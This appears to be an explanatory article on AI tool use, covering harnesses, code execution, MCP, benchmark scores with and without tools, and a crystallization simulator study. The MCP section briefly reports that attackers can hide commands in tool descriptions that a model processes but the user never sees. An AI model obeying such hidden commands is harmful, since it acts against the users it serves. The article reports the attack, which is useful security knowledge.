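# How tool use extends what AI systems can do: code execution, scientific simulators and financial simulators

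## What does it mean for an AI system to use a tool?

Tool use means connecting a language model to outside software or equipment so that the model can request an operation and get the result back. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can also write program code and structured requests, since these are text too. Without tools, it can only produce text, and what it has learned is limited to its training data. With tools, it can look up today's interest rate, run a statistical analysis, start a simulation of a chemical reaction or place an order on a stock exchange.

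Researchers were building such connections by 2021, and commercial products from companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now routinely include them. The examples in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), range from a calculator to a scientific simulation engine to a full desktop computer. A tool, in this sense, is anything outside the model that does the work and returns a result.

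### One request, from question to answer

Suppose someone asks for the total weight of 48,317 crates of 2,906 grams each, and the developer has connected a calculator. Before the model processes the question, the surrounding program inserts a description of the calculator into the model's input. The description contains a name, a sentence or two on what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema (a formal list of the inputs it accepts). According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the description goes into the system message (standing instructions that precede the conversation) in a syntax the model was trained on.

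The model then continues the text, as it always does. Instead of an answer it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the inputs:

```
{"id": "call_1", "tool": "calculator", "input": "48317 * 2906"}
```

Its output stops there. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The program around the model, known as the harness, reads the call, does the multiplication with ordinary code and adds the result to the text. It repeats the id, so that results stay matched to their calls when there are several:

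```
{"id": "call_1", "result": "140409202"}
```

The harness sends the tool description, question, call and result back to the model, which continues by telling the user that the crates weigh about 140.4 tonnes. The calculator did only the multiplication, and the model did everything else. That included choosing to multiply and converting grams to tonnes, and the model could have got either of those wrong even with a perfect calculator.

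The model also can do little to check the calculator. Anthropic explains that Claude receives the tool's schema and the result, but never the tool's code. The model therefore can't tell a faulty calculator from a sound one unless the number is implausible.

Many tasks need more than one call, so the harness runs a loop. It carries out each tool call the model makes and sends back the result, until the model gives a reply with no tool call. A model that runs in such a loop, reading each result before choosing what to do next, is an agent. The word has no agreed definition, but van Duijn and colleagues similarly describe an agent as a language model plus a harness.

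If a call fails, the harness can return the error message to the model as text, just as it returns a result, and the model can try something else. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude usually makes two or three corrected attempts before apologizing to the user.

Since the harness carries out the calls, it also sets the limits. It can cap the number of rounds, reject a request, or hold a payment until a person approves it. A model may be able to write a correct refund request, but the harness's setup determines whether the refund goes out and whether anyone reviews it first. Claims about what AI systems "can do" often fail to separate the model's ability from what the harness allows.

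A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and tool descriptions, calls and results all count toward that limit. OpenAI suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and letting the model search for the rest when it needs them. On long tasks the results pile up, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that a model may then lose track of its original goal. The harness has to summarize old results, keep a running note of the plan, or bring back only what the current step requires. How long an agent can usefully work therefore depends partly on the harness, which is separate from the model.

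### Four things a tool can supply

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* sorts tools by whether their code runs in the developer's application or on Anthropic's servers. That distinction matters to an engineer who has to write the loop, but sorting tools by what they supply is more useful for understanding what they add to a system's abilities.

| What the tool supplies | Examples | A typical way to go wrong |
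|---|---|---|
| Information | Web search, a database query, the current weather | The source is false or out of date |
| Calculation | A calculator, a test for prime numbers, a statistics program | The model asked for the wrong calculation |
| Simulated outcomes | A program that computes how a molecule would move, or how a portfolio would fare if interest rates rose | The simulator's assumptions do not fit the world |
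| Changes in the world | Sending an email, issuing a refund, moving a robot arm, placing a trade | The mistake has already happened when the result arrives |

Calculation and simulation both return computed numbers, but a simulated outcome depends on more than its inputs. The product of two numbers follows from the numbers alone, while a simulation also relies on equations and settings that someone chose to describe a molecule or a market. A simulator can therefore execute its equations without error and still give an answer that experiments or market data would not support.

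Action tools change something outside the model, so a bad call can be harder to undo than with other tools. An agent can search again after a bad search, but it can't unsend an email that went to the wrong person. Van Duijn and colleagues want the agent to pause for a person's confirmation before actions such as a financial transaction or a critical email.

### Why code execution is the most general tool

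Code execution means running a program that the model has written and returning its output. Unlike a calculator or a weather tool, it has no fixed purpose. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) describe a simple form in which the model reads a problem in ordinary language and writes a program, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the answer. They note that any solver, interpreter or compiler could replace the Python interpreter.

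One of their examples shows how the model and the interpreter divide the work. The question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, a lettuce, two tables, a cabbage, two onions and three fridges, and asks for the number of vegetables. The model decides which items are vegetables and lists them with their quantities, and the interpreter adds these up to get seven. If the model had left out the cabbage, the interpreter would have returned six without reporting an error. Code execution prevents calculation errors but doesn't correct a misreading of the problem.

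Code is more than a better calculator because a program can itself be a tool. An agent that has to clean 40 data files in the same odd format can write a function for the first file, save it, and call it by name for the other 39. It can also write a small simulator, run it under a thousand different settings, and write a second program to sort the output. Nobody has to foresee these tools or describe them beforehand. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a partial example, a system called Healer. When a running program hits an error, a language model writes a short piece of code to repair the program's state, and the program continues without a restart.

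Desktop control, where the tool calls are mouse clicks and keystrokes, is almost as broad as code execution, and it lets an agent use software that can only be operated through a screen. But it gives the agent programs that other people have written, whereas code execution lets the agent write a program when the one it needs doesn't exist.

Code execution is a general tool, but the sandbox, the isolated computing environment in which the code runs, limits what an agent can do with it. With no network connection and no files, the agent can do little beyond calculating and simulating. If the sandbox has web access, the agent can also look up information. If it also has the password to a trading account, the agent can place orders with a few lines of Python, whether or not anyone meant to provide a trading tool. Knowing that an agent "has code execution" therefore reveals little about what it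 can do unless one also knows what the sandbox can reach.

### How models learned to call tools

The research systems of 2021 to 2023 are old by 2026 standards, but they show a problem that is hard to see in current products. A model trained only to predict ordinary text has not learned the format of a valid command, so developers have to teach it that format.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) connected OpenAI's model GPT-3 to a text-only web browser, with commands for searching, following links, scrolling and quoting passages. The model learned to use the browser by imitating about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with it. At each step, the model received a written summary of the browser's state, which was its only memory of what it had done. It could take up to 100 actions to answer a question.

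Later, in *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got their main results without any further training. They put one to six worked examples before each task and let PaLM, a large Google model, continue in the same style. Each example interleaved thoughts, actions and observations. An action might be a Wikipedia search, and an observation the sentences it returned. A thought changed nothing outside the model and only added text for later steps to build on. Agents today run recognizably the same loop. A common failure in *ReAct* was that the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions.

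Yao and colleagues credited the gains to the combination of reasoning and acting. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, one of the original test beds, depended instead on how closely the worked examples resembled the task. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt it. These results weaken the claim that interleaved thoughts made the model a better planner, but they don't undermine the loop as a way to get fresh results into the model's text, and that use has survived. Dependence on examples also seems to have faded, since OpenAI now warns developers that adding examples may make its reasoning models perform worse.

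Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way for a model to produce its own training material. The model went through ordinary web text and proposed places where a tool call might help. The researchers ran the calls and kept only those that made the following words easier to predict. In symbols, they kept a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the model's prediction error on the following words when it has seen the call and its result, L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with a call but no result, and τ is a threshold. A call whose wording alone gave the answer away would thus not pass. The test was demanding: raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of texts with calculator calls from 3,680 to 138.

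After training on the surviving texts, the model inserted tool calls on its own. In one sentence about 400 of 1,400 participants passing a test, it wrote a request to divide the numbers, the calculator returned 0.29, and the model continued the sentence with "29%". As in the crate example, generation stopped for the result and then resumed. Toolformer used tools but was not an agent, because Schick and colleagues allowed at most one call per text. They feared that the model would otherwise keep calling tools and never produce any output.

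OpenAI made the method available to developers in 2023 under the name function calling. Since then, tool formats have become part of model training. Anthropic describes Claude as "optimized on thousands of successful trajectories" that use the exact formats of its standard tools, including a command line, a text editor and a browser. The company says, without giving figures, that Claude calls these tools more reliably and recovers from errors better than it would with custom tools that did the same job.

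Learning from successful attempts is the basic idea of reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule grades a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic does not name its algorithm in that guide. The approach goes back to WebGPT, where it brought only a modest benefit. Human judges preferred the reinforcement-trained model's answers to those of a model trained only by imitation 58% of the time. The preference rose to 68% when the imitation-only model instead wrote 64 answers to each question and a second model chose the best one, again compared with the imitation-only model's ordinary answers.

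### What is standard in 2026

Models from the large providers now return tool calls in a structured form and can make several at once. With OpenAI's strict mode, calls reliably fit the schema, but they can still contain the wrong city or amount. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where a single request may trigger several rounds of searching and computing before the developer sees a reply.

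The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Before MCP, each application tended to need its own connector for each tool, so ten applications and fifty tools could require 500 connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool implements the standard once, for a total of 60 implementations. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, a program that, on request, lists the available tools with a plain-language description of each and the inputs it expects. The application passes this list to the model, forwards the model's calls to the server and adds the results to the text the model reads. The server can run on the user's own computer or on a remote one reached over the internet.

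OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and that December Anthropic transferred it to a foundation that OpenAI co-founded under the Linux Foundation. MCP covers only the connection. The application must still manage the text that builds up, as van Duijn and colleagues note. The protocol also does not ensure that a tool's description is honest. The model reads the description in the same text as its instructions, and in April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed that an attacker can hide commands there that the model processes but the user never sees.

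## How much more can a model do with tools, and why?

Tools extend what a language model can do by adding their output to the text it reads next. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Tools help mainly by calculating exactly, supplying facts that the weights don't hold, testing proposed answers, and storing work that would not fit in the context window. The gain varies a lot. On one hard exam in 2026, it ranged from 5.5 to 17.3 percentage points across three models, and in some experiments extra tool use brought no gain.

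### One multiplication, in text and in code

To multiply 483,920,175,638 by 729,104,856,317 without tools, a model has to produce the answer as tokens, the short pieces of text (here a few digits each) that it predicts one at a time from left to right. But carries move from right to left. The twelfth digit from the right, for example, depends on twelve products of single digits plus whatever carried over from the eleven columns to its right. A model that writes the answer without intermediate steps therefore has to choose the leading digits before it has written down any carries.

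A model multiplies large numbers more accurately if it writes out the working first, but each step in a long calculation adds a chance of error. Long multiplication of two 12-digit numbers takes 12 × 12 = 144 single-digit products, followed by the additions. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gets each product right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. It would then get all 144 right in about 87% of attempts (0.999¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.87). At 99% per product, the figure drops to about 24%, before counting any mistakes in the additions.

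With code execution, the model writes one line:

```
print(483920175638 * 729104856317)
```

Python returns 352828550127441393805246. The model still has to copy the numbers correctly, which is much easier than multiplying them. The result is exact because Python keeps whole numbers of any length. Excel keeps only 15 significant digits and would turn the last nine digits of this product into zeros.

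Code saves text as well as errors. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, point out that a loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, while a model checking the same numbers in prose would have to write something about each one. One of their examples is a competition problem about polygons inscribed in a circle, with m sides of one length and n sides of another. The question is how many pairs (m, n), each up to 100, allow such a polygon. The model first reasoned its way to an equation,

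m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

and then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution. The program returned 940, which the model gave as its answer.

### Facts, checks and storage

A model's weights hold a compressed and uneven record of its training text. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that models' recall of scholarly references rises along an S-shaped curve with model size and the amount of training text on the topic. Where recall is lowest, models produce plausible references with invented details. Model size and topic frequency together accounted for about 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models.

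A search tool gets around both limits and can also supply news from after the training data ends. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, gives June 2026 as the end of their knowledge.

However, a model can answer a question wrongly even when its weights contain the fact. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning led models to recall about 27% more facts on average without looking anything up. The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, so the models must already have stored the extra facts but been unable to recall them. Some of the facts that a search tool supplies are probably also stored in the model already.

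Checking helps because testing an answer is often easier than finding one. An agent that has written a function to sort dates can run it on a few lists and see whether the order is right. Lin and Xu note that a failed test lets a model abandon a wrong approach after a few tokens, before it builds on it.

The strictest checkers are proof assistants such as Lean 4, which verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. However, *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025) points out that a compiler cannot check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. If the model leaves out the condition that a number must be positive, Lean may accept a valid proof of a different theorem.

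A file or database can hold far more than the context window, but the number of reads an agent needs to find something in it depends heavily on how the agent organizes it. In *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026), an agent that scans N stored pages one by one needs on the order of N reads to answer a query, while an agent with an index needs on the order of log_b N, where b is the number of index entries to choose from at each step. With a million pages and b = 100, the index cuts the number of reads from as many as a million to roughly three.

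Agents can store tools too, but the evidence that this helps is weaker. In *Tool-Creating LLM Agents Gain Little from Keeping Their Tools*, Suppa and Kopčan had agents build a tool for a task and then either keep it for later tasks or throw it away. They used four models and two benchmarks, one of 148 programming tasks and one of 50 airline customer-service tasks. Over ten comparisons, keeping the tools changed the score by a median of +0.4 percentage points and a mean of −0.4, with a range from −9.5 to +6.0. These results count against the common claim that agents steadily improve as their tool library grows, but they may not apply to one long job that needs the same function 40 times, because both benchmarks consist of separate tasks.

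### What the theorems prove

Lin and Xu also give a formal proof that tools expand what a model can do. Their proof starts from the model's *support*, the set of all outputs that have a probability above zero for a given prompt. According to an earlier theorem by Wu and colleagues, reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers cannot add outputs to this set and can only change how likely the existing ones are. Since a model gives almost any string a tiny probability, Lin and Xu work with the *empirical support*, the set of outputs whose probability is at least a threshold ε.

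They then imagine a function H that assigns a random string of m bits to each input and always returns the same string for the same input. A model with a tool that computes H can ask for the string. A model without the tool can only guess it. Let y* be a solution that contains the string, p(y*) the probability that the model with the tool produces it, and q(y*) the probability for the same model without the tool. Then

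q(y*) = p(y*) · 2⁻ᵐ

For m = 256, the output length of the hash function SHA-256, the factor is about 10⁻⁷⁷. We can therefore choose ε so that y* is in the empirical support only when the model has the tool.

The proof shows that such tasks exist, but Lin and Xu picked one on which no amount of reasoning could help, and few real tasks are like that. A careful model can do the 12-digit multiplication in text, by contrast. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a model with a tool will find text-only solutions as often as before, though it can still write any of them by not calling the tool.

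The second theorem is closer to practice because it concerns length. It assumes a fixed budget of B tokens shared by the prompt, the model's output and the tool's results. If an algorithm's written-out steps grow with the size of the problem, they eventually exceed B, while the program for the same algorithm stays short. So for any budget, a model can carry out some strategies with an interpreter that it can't carry out in text.

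Two assumptions limit this result. First, the data must already be somewhere the program can read it. A system of 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns, for example, has a million coefficients, too many for the model to type within the budget. Second, Lin and Xu count tokens but not computing time, so a two-line program that tries every 256-bit key uses few tokens even though it would never finish.

They tested the theory on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with 512 hard competition problems. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. With one attempt, the model with Python solved 51.3% and the text-only model 35.9%. With 256 attempts, they solved 82.0% and 68.4%. Of all 512 problems, 15.4% were solved only by the model with Python in those 256 attempts, and 1.8% only by the text-only model, a small loss that the gap in the proof allows.

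However, some of the difference at one attempt is probably due to training. Lin and Xu trained the tool-using model with reinforcement learning on 10,000 problems, while the text-only scores appear to come from Qwen3-8B without that training. Training is a less likely explanation for the difference at 256 attempts, because earlier work that they cite found that text-only reinforcement learning tends to help with single attempts and can even hurt when a model gets many.

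Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) prove a separate set of theorems about facts in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*. They compare memorizing facts in a model's weights with learning to look them up, which they call in-tool learning. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as "Kim Perial", "birthplace" and "United Kingdom". They prove that if a model relies on its weights, the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to the number of facts. With a suitable database, a model of fixed size can recall the facts about any number of people, because it only has to copy the name and attribute into a query and copy the value into its answer.

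Odonnat, Houliston and colleagues (2026) describe the supporting experiments in slides on the same work. They trained small models from scratch and looked for the smallest that could recall at least 95% of the facts. This size grew in proportion to the number of facts for models that memorized them, but levelled off for models with a database. When the dataset was small, even the models with a database memorized the facts. They learned to write queries that also worked on databases not used in training only when there were more facts.

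These theorems assume a complete and correct database and a question that specifies exactly what to look up. They do not cover a model that must choose between two conflicting web pages, or one that fails to recognize when it should look something up. The lower bound is also strict only for facts independent of one another. In the experiments, related facts took fewer parameters to memorize.

### Scores with and without tools in 2026

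*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Developers often report a model's scores on it both with and without tools. All six scores here are self-reported. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a page titled *Humanity's Last Exam* that reproduces Anthropic's results, and those for Claude Mythos 5 come from a Hacker News post listing numbers from Anthropic's earlier *System Card*. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* took the DeepSeek figures from the developer's model card.

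| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 |

The model with the lowest score without tools gained the most from them. That would make sense if it had more facts to look up, but three models are too few to establish a pattern, and DeepSeek's model card doesn't describe its tools. The two Claude models are easier to compare. Mythos 5 scored 2.2 points higher than Mythos Preview without tools and 0.2 points (about five questions) lower with them. Perhaps the newer model had learned some of what the older one had to look up.

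"With tools" also covers more than one change. Mythos Preview had web search, a way to open web pages, code execution, and code that could call tools. The harness also condensed the accumulated text every 50,000 tokens, so the model could work through up to 3 million tokens in total. The 7.9-point difference therefore combines the effects of new facts, exact calculation and much longer work, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

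Web search creates another problem because some pages discuss the exam's questions. Anthropic blocked known pages, had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read every transcript for signs that Mythos Preview had found an answer on such a page, and marked confirmed cases wrong. When Anthropic (2026) improved this detection for Opus 4.6's own results, it found three more cases and lowered the model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. The improved check may still have missed some cases. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists partly because other leaderboards often mix scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions.

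A larger gap appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which the player has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed.

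Astra could act in the environments under both harnesses, so those 37.2 points don't measure the gain from tools. The harnesses differed in how they managed the growing record of moves and results, which affects what information the model still has when it chooses its next move. The comparison is evidence for the value of storage and memory management. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing Astra with other models.

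Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure such gains in a common unit in 2023, when tool use was still new (*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*). They asked how much more computing power (compute) training would need to produce the same improvement without the tool. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with a tool, and matching that score without the tool would take compute C′, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

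Davidson and colleagues estimated that tools improved Toolformer's results on tests of facts, mathematics and dates as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have. They based this on Toolformer beating GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Teaching Toolformer to use its tools took about 0.1% of the original training compute. For WebGPT, they estimated a gain equivalent to more than 13 times the training compute on one question-answering test. They worked from other people's published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also warned that such gains are often narrow. For example, a calculator might improve a model's arithmetic as much as 20 times the training compute would, but it wouldn't improve translation. The estimates are for models of that period and can't be applied to those of 2026.

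### When tools do not help

A model can use tools more without getting better results. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to call Python earlier. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the answer to about 1,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy on AIME25, a set of American competition problems, showed no statistically significant change. Lin and Xu count this as a success because they changed the model's habits without harming its performance.

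A model may also choose the wrong tool or use the right one badly. Hao, Jin and colleagues found in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* that models often fail at tasks with several steps because they don't know enough about the tools. Knowledge drawn from particular past cases reliably helped, while abstract knowledge about the purpose of a request helped little. This is in tension with OpenAI's warning that examples can make its reasoning models perform worse, so the best form of instruction probably depends on the model.

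Adding more tools can make it harder for the model to choose between them, and it costs money even when the model doesn't use them. If 60 tools each have a 300-token description, the model has to process 18,000 tokens before the user's question. *ParaTool* (2026) draws on earlier work to link long tool documentation to a higher risk of invented content and higher running costs.

Misplaced trust in a tool's result is harder to spot. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) describes language tasks on which the model made every tool call correctly, and all its wrong answers were due to the tool's errors. Bad results also stay in the text and can mislead the model later, so the method in *PruneTIR* (2026) removes erroneous calls while the model is still working.

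Hao, Cao and colleagues (2024) warned in *CITI* that heavy training on tool calls can damage a model's general performance. However, when Odonnat and colleagues trained existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters to query a database, the models kept their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Training them to memorize the same facts lowered those scores. The models may have kept their scores because they had to learn only one simple kind of query.

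Running costs vary even more than the benefit. Davidson and colleagues found no extra running cost for Toolformer, but about 80 times the usual cost for an agent that tried many solutions to programming problems. A few extra percentage points on an exam can be expensive when the system may use up to 3 million tokens on a question.

### Does the ability belong to the model or the tool?

A model's score with tools includes work that Python or a search engine did. Similarly, a person with a calculator can solve more multiplication problems without getting better at multiplication.

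The objection is right for some tasks. A model that sends the 12-digit product to Python has not learned to multiply, and its old error rate comes back if the interpreter is unavailable. If an agent finds an exam answer on a web page, its score reflects what the author of that page knew. Anthropic in effect accepts this when it marks such answers wrong.

The objection fails for the polygon problem. A Python interpreter returns a syntax error if it is given the question in English. The model had to turn the geometry into an equation and decide which pairs to test before Python could compute anything. The division between model and tool is even clearer in the database experiments. The facts were in the database, but the models that could query unfamiliar databases had learned a general skill, which was stored in their weights.

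Lin and Xu add that tools helped even where there was little to compute. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far each competition problem could be solved by a standard algorithm. On the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with Python was still about 9 points ahead after 256 attempts. In the transcripts, they saw it use code to test guesses before committing to an argument. This suggests that Python helped the model with more than calculation, although the difference in training affects this comparison too.

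The model scored 35.9% on the competition problems without Python and 15.4 points higher with it. That gain depends on the model as well as on Python, because the same interpreter would not have helped a model that could not write Python or one that could already solve every problem in text.

The position paper "Tools Are All You Need", in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), makes the more radical claim that a language model combined with outside programs is sufficient for true artificial intelligence. The programs would do the formal reasoning, while the model would make quick judgments and translate problems into formal language. On this view, it hardly matters which part did the reasoning. The claim goes well beyond the evidence, and the approach relies heavily on the model's translations, which can contain mistakes that a compiler misses.

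van Duijn and colleagues frame the issue as a choice of what to study: the model, the whole system, or the system together with its environment. The right choice depends on the decision at hand. A company that wants an agent to handle refunds should test the whole system with the tools it will actually have. Someone who wants to know whether a new model is better than the last one should keep the harness the same, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with its Standard harness. For judging how dangerous a model could become, a test without tools is too lenient, because other people can add tools after its release at little cost. Davidson and colleagues therefore proposed a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the level of ability that developers consider hazardous.

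## What does a scientific simulator add, and when can its answer be trusted?

A scientific simulator lets a model find out what would happen if a condition changed, such as the temperature in a chemical reactor or the shape of a car. Without one, the model has to rely on what it has learned about similar cases, which works for well-studied questions. But probably nobody has published what happens when one particular drug solution cools from 63 °C at 5.25 °C per hour, so the model would have to use a rule of thumb.

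*Simulate, Reason, Decide* (Yang, Li and Rodríguez, 2026) describes simulators as particularly valuable where a real experiment would be expensive, risky or unethical. A health authority can't rerun an epidemic to compare closing schools with keeping them open, but it can simulate both. The simulated outcome depends on the starting conditions, on parameters such as how infectious the virus is, and on the simulator's equations.

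### Changing one input at a time

The basic experiment compares two runs. Let x be the full list of inputs and f(x) the simulator's output. The second run uses

x′ = x + d

where d is zero for every input except the one under study. The difference between f(x′) and f(x) is the effect of that one change, because everything else stayed the same. A laboratory can't fully guarantee this, since solvent batches differ and rooms warm up. A simulator can, apart from any random numbers, which the user can fix or average out.

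Changing one input at a time can still miss effects that appear only when inputs change together. For example, if f(a, b) = ab and both inputs start at 0, raising only a to 1 gives f(1, 0) = 0 and raising only b to 1 gives f(0, 1) = 0, so neither input seems to matter. Raising both to 1 gives f(1, 1) = 1. An agent that tested each input separately could run every simulation correctly and still wrongly report that the inputs have no effect.

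Testing every combination solves this, but ten inputs with two values each require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, compared with 11 for changing one input at a time. A compromise is to run a chosen fraction of the combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to find out which of four add-ons improved an agent. They first ran eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single add-on would not be mixed up with the joint effect of a pair.

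### A reversal in drug crystallization

In *LLM Agents Perform Controlled Experiments Using Simulation Models*, Xia, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) built a system for the drug company AstraZeneca around the basic experiment. The system deals with cooling crystallization, in which a drug is dissolved in hot solvent and comes out as crystals because the solution can hold less of it as it cools. New crystals form while existing ones grow, and the balance between the two determines the final crystal size.

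The system uses one ordinary program and five agents based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Agents turn the user's question into a list of requirements, plan which comparisons to make, and write Python calls with specific input values. The program runs those calls on the simulator and returns the results. A model that can read images then describes the plots, and a last agent writes up the recommendation.

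One user wanted crystals with a median size of 50 micrometres and asked what to change. GPT-4o alone answered that the current cooling rate of 5.25 °C per hour might produce small crystals, and suggested slowing to about 3 °C per hour. The full system compared the two rates in the simulator and found that the faster one gave more solid drug, a larger median size and a narrower spread of sizes, so it advised cooling even faster than 5.25 °C per hour.

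GPT-4o's answer follows the usual rule. Fast cooling makes the solution supersaturated, meaning it holds more of the drug than it can stably keep, so many new crystals form and share the material. The rule has exceptions, and the simulator might have captured one. Its physical equations and fitted parameters could reflect something about this process that the general rule leaves out, such as existing crystals growing unusually fast.

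There are also good reasons to suspect an artefact. Xia and colleagues give no median sizes for the two runs, so readers can't tell whether 50 micrometres is above or below the median size at the faster rate. The advice also goes beyond both simulated rates. And the system's own explanation is that faster cooling causes more new crystals to form, which would normally make the crystals smaller.

The faster run may have produced a greater mass of solid drug because it ended at a lower temperature, as it would have if both simulations covered the same length of time. After eight hours, for instance, cooling at 5.25 °C per hour brings the solution from 63 °C to 21 °C, while cooling at 3 °C per hour only brings it to 39 °C. The colder solution would have released more of the drug, and its crystals could be larger because crystallization was further along. The slower run would need 14 hours to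 reach 21 °C. Running both simulations to the same final temperature would be an easy first check.

A laboratory could then settle the matter by starting identical batches at 63 °C and cooling them to the same final temperature at 3, 5.25 and, say, 8 °C per hour, with several batches at each rate. Technicians would hold each batch at the final temperature until its concentration stopped changing, and then measure the crystals. If faster cooling gave larger crystals in these batches, the reversal would be real, and the batches cooled at 8 °C per hour would test the advice to cool faster than 5.25 °C per hour. If faster cooling gave larger crystals only when the technicians stopped all batches after the same time, the reversal would come from an unfair comparison. If slower cooling gave larger crystals in both comparisons, the simulator would be wrong about this process.

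The rest of the evaluation has a similar gap between specific advice and correct advice. Xia and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions on five crystallization tasks:

| Version | Vague expressions per 1,000 words | Correctness (1 to 5) | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Hypotheses confirmed by the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 13.7 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 76% |
| No requirement analysis | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 45% |
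| No simulator | 51.3 | below 3 | below 3 | not applicable |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.1 | below 3 | below 3 | not applicable |

Counting vague expressions favours confident answers, whether or not the confidence is justified. A hypothesis counts as confirmed when the simulator's output matches GPT-4o's prediction and the change moves the output towards the goal, so an error in the simulator can confirm a false hypothesis. Only the correctness ratings draw on outside knowledge, and they come from two specialists. Both reviewed the whole reasoning process, so they could presumably tell which answers used simulations. They also considered answers scoring below 3 too vague to use, which is a different fault from being wrong.

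The full system analysed the requirements before running simulations, and 94% of its simulator calls were appropriate. Without that step, the share fell to 65%. The full system still made only 64% of the calls that the raters considered necessary.

The study provides good evidence that a simulator makes GPT-4o's advice more specific, but much weaker evidence that it makes the advice correct. Newer models might give more specific answers without a simulator, which would reduce the simulator's advantage. Outsiders can't easily test this because the simulator is proprietary.

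### Can agents set up the simulation themselves?

The crystallization agents called functions that engineers had already prepared. Turning a question into a working simulation is a separate problem, and researchers first tried it on easy cases. *Mind's Eye* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2022) translated physics questions into code for the physics engine MuJoCo and put the simulated outcome into the language model's prompt. Average accuracy on 39 tasks rose by 27.9 percentage points without worked examples and by 46.0 points with them. These were textbook questions about moving objects, so there were few ways to set up the simulation incorrectly.

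Research simulators tolerate far fewer mistakes. Many require an input deck, a set of files that specify the geometry, materials, equations, numerical methods and outputs. Ho and colleagues worked mainly with GEOS, which simulates underground processes such as carbon dioxide storage. Its decks have ten sections, names must match across sections, and some terms are nearly identical, such as DruckerPrager and ExtendedDruckerPrager. A scientist new to such a program can spend days getting a first deck to run.

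They took an existing coding agent, Claude Code, and added a short list of GEOS vocabulary, a search tool for the documentation, and a program that checks whether the deck is valid. A further add-on stopped the agent from finishing until the deck passed the check. On one of the easier tasks, an agent with two of these add-ons took about five minutes to reach a score of at least 0.90 for similarity to a reference deck. A geoscientist who had never used GEOS needed about three hours to reach 0.93. The comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, since a GEOS developer estimated that an experienced user would need less than half an hour. Because the score measures similarity, a deck can also score well and still contain one wrong number that spoils the result.

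The vocabulary list and the checker did little to prevent wrong numbers. Across 51 runs, they reduced the number in which a missing section was the main fault from 6 to 3, but the number with wrong values only fell from 12 to 11. The checker can confirm that a permeability is a number in the right place, but not that it is the correct value for the rock in question.

Ho and colleagues also removed up to half of the text from the instructions and gave the agents a way to ask a simulated supervisor for the missing values. The agents asked in only two of 64 trials. They mostly copied values from example files that came with GEOS. The decks scored only slightly worse, perhaps because the test tasks resembled the examples, but an actual reservoir might not resemble them.

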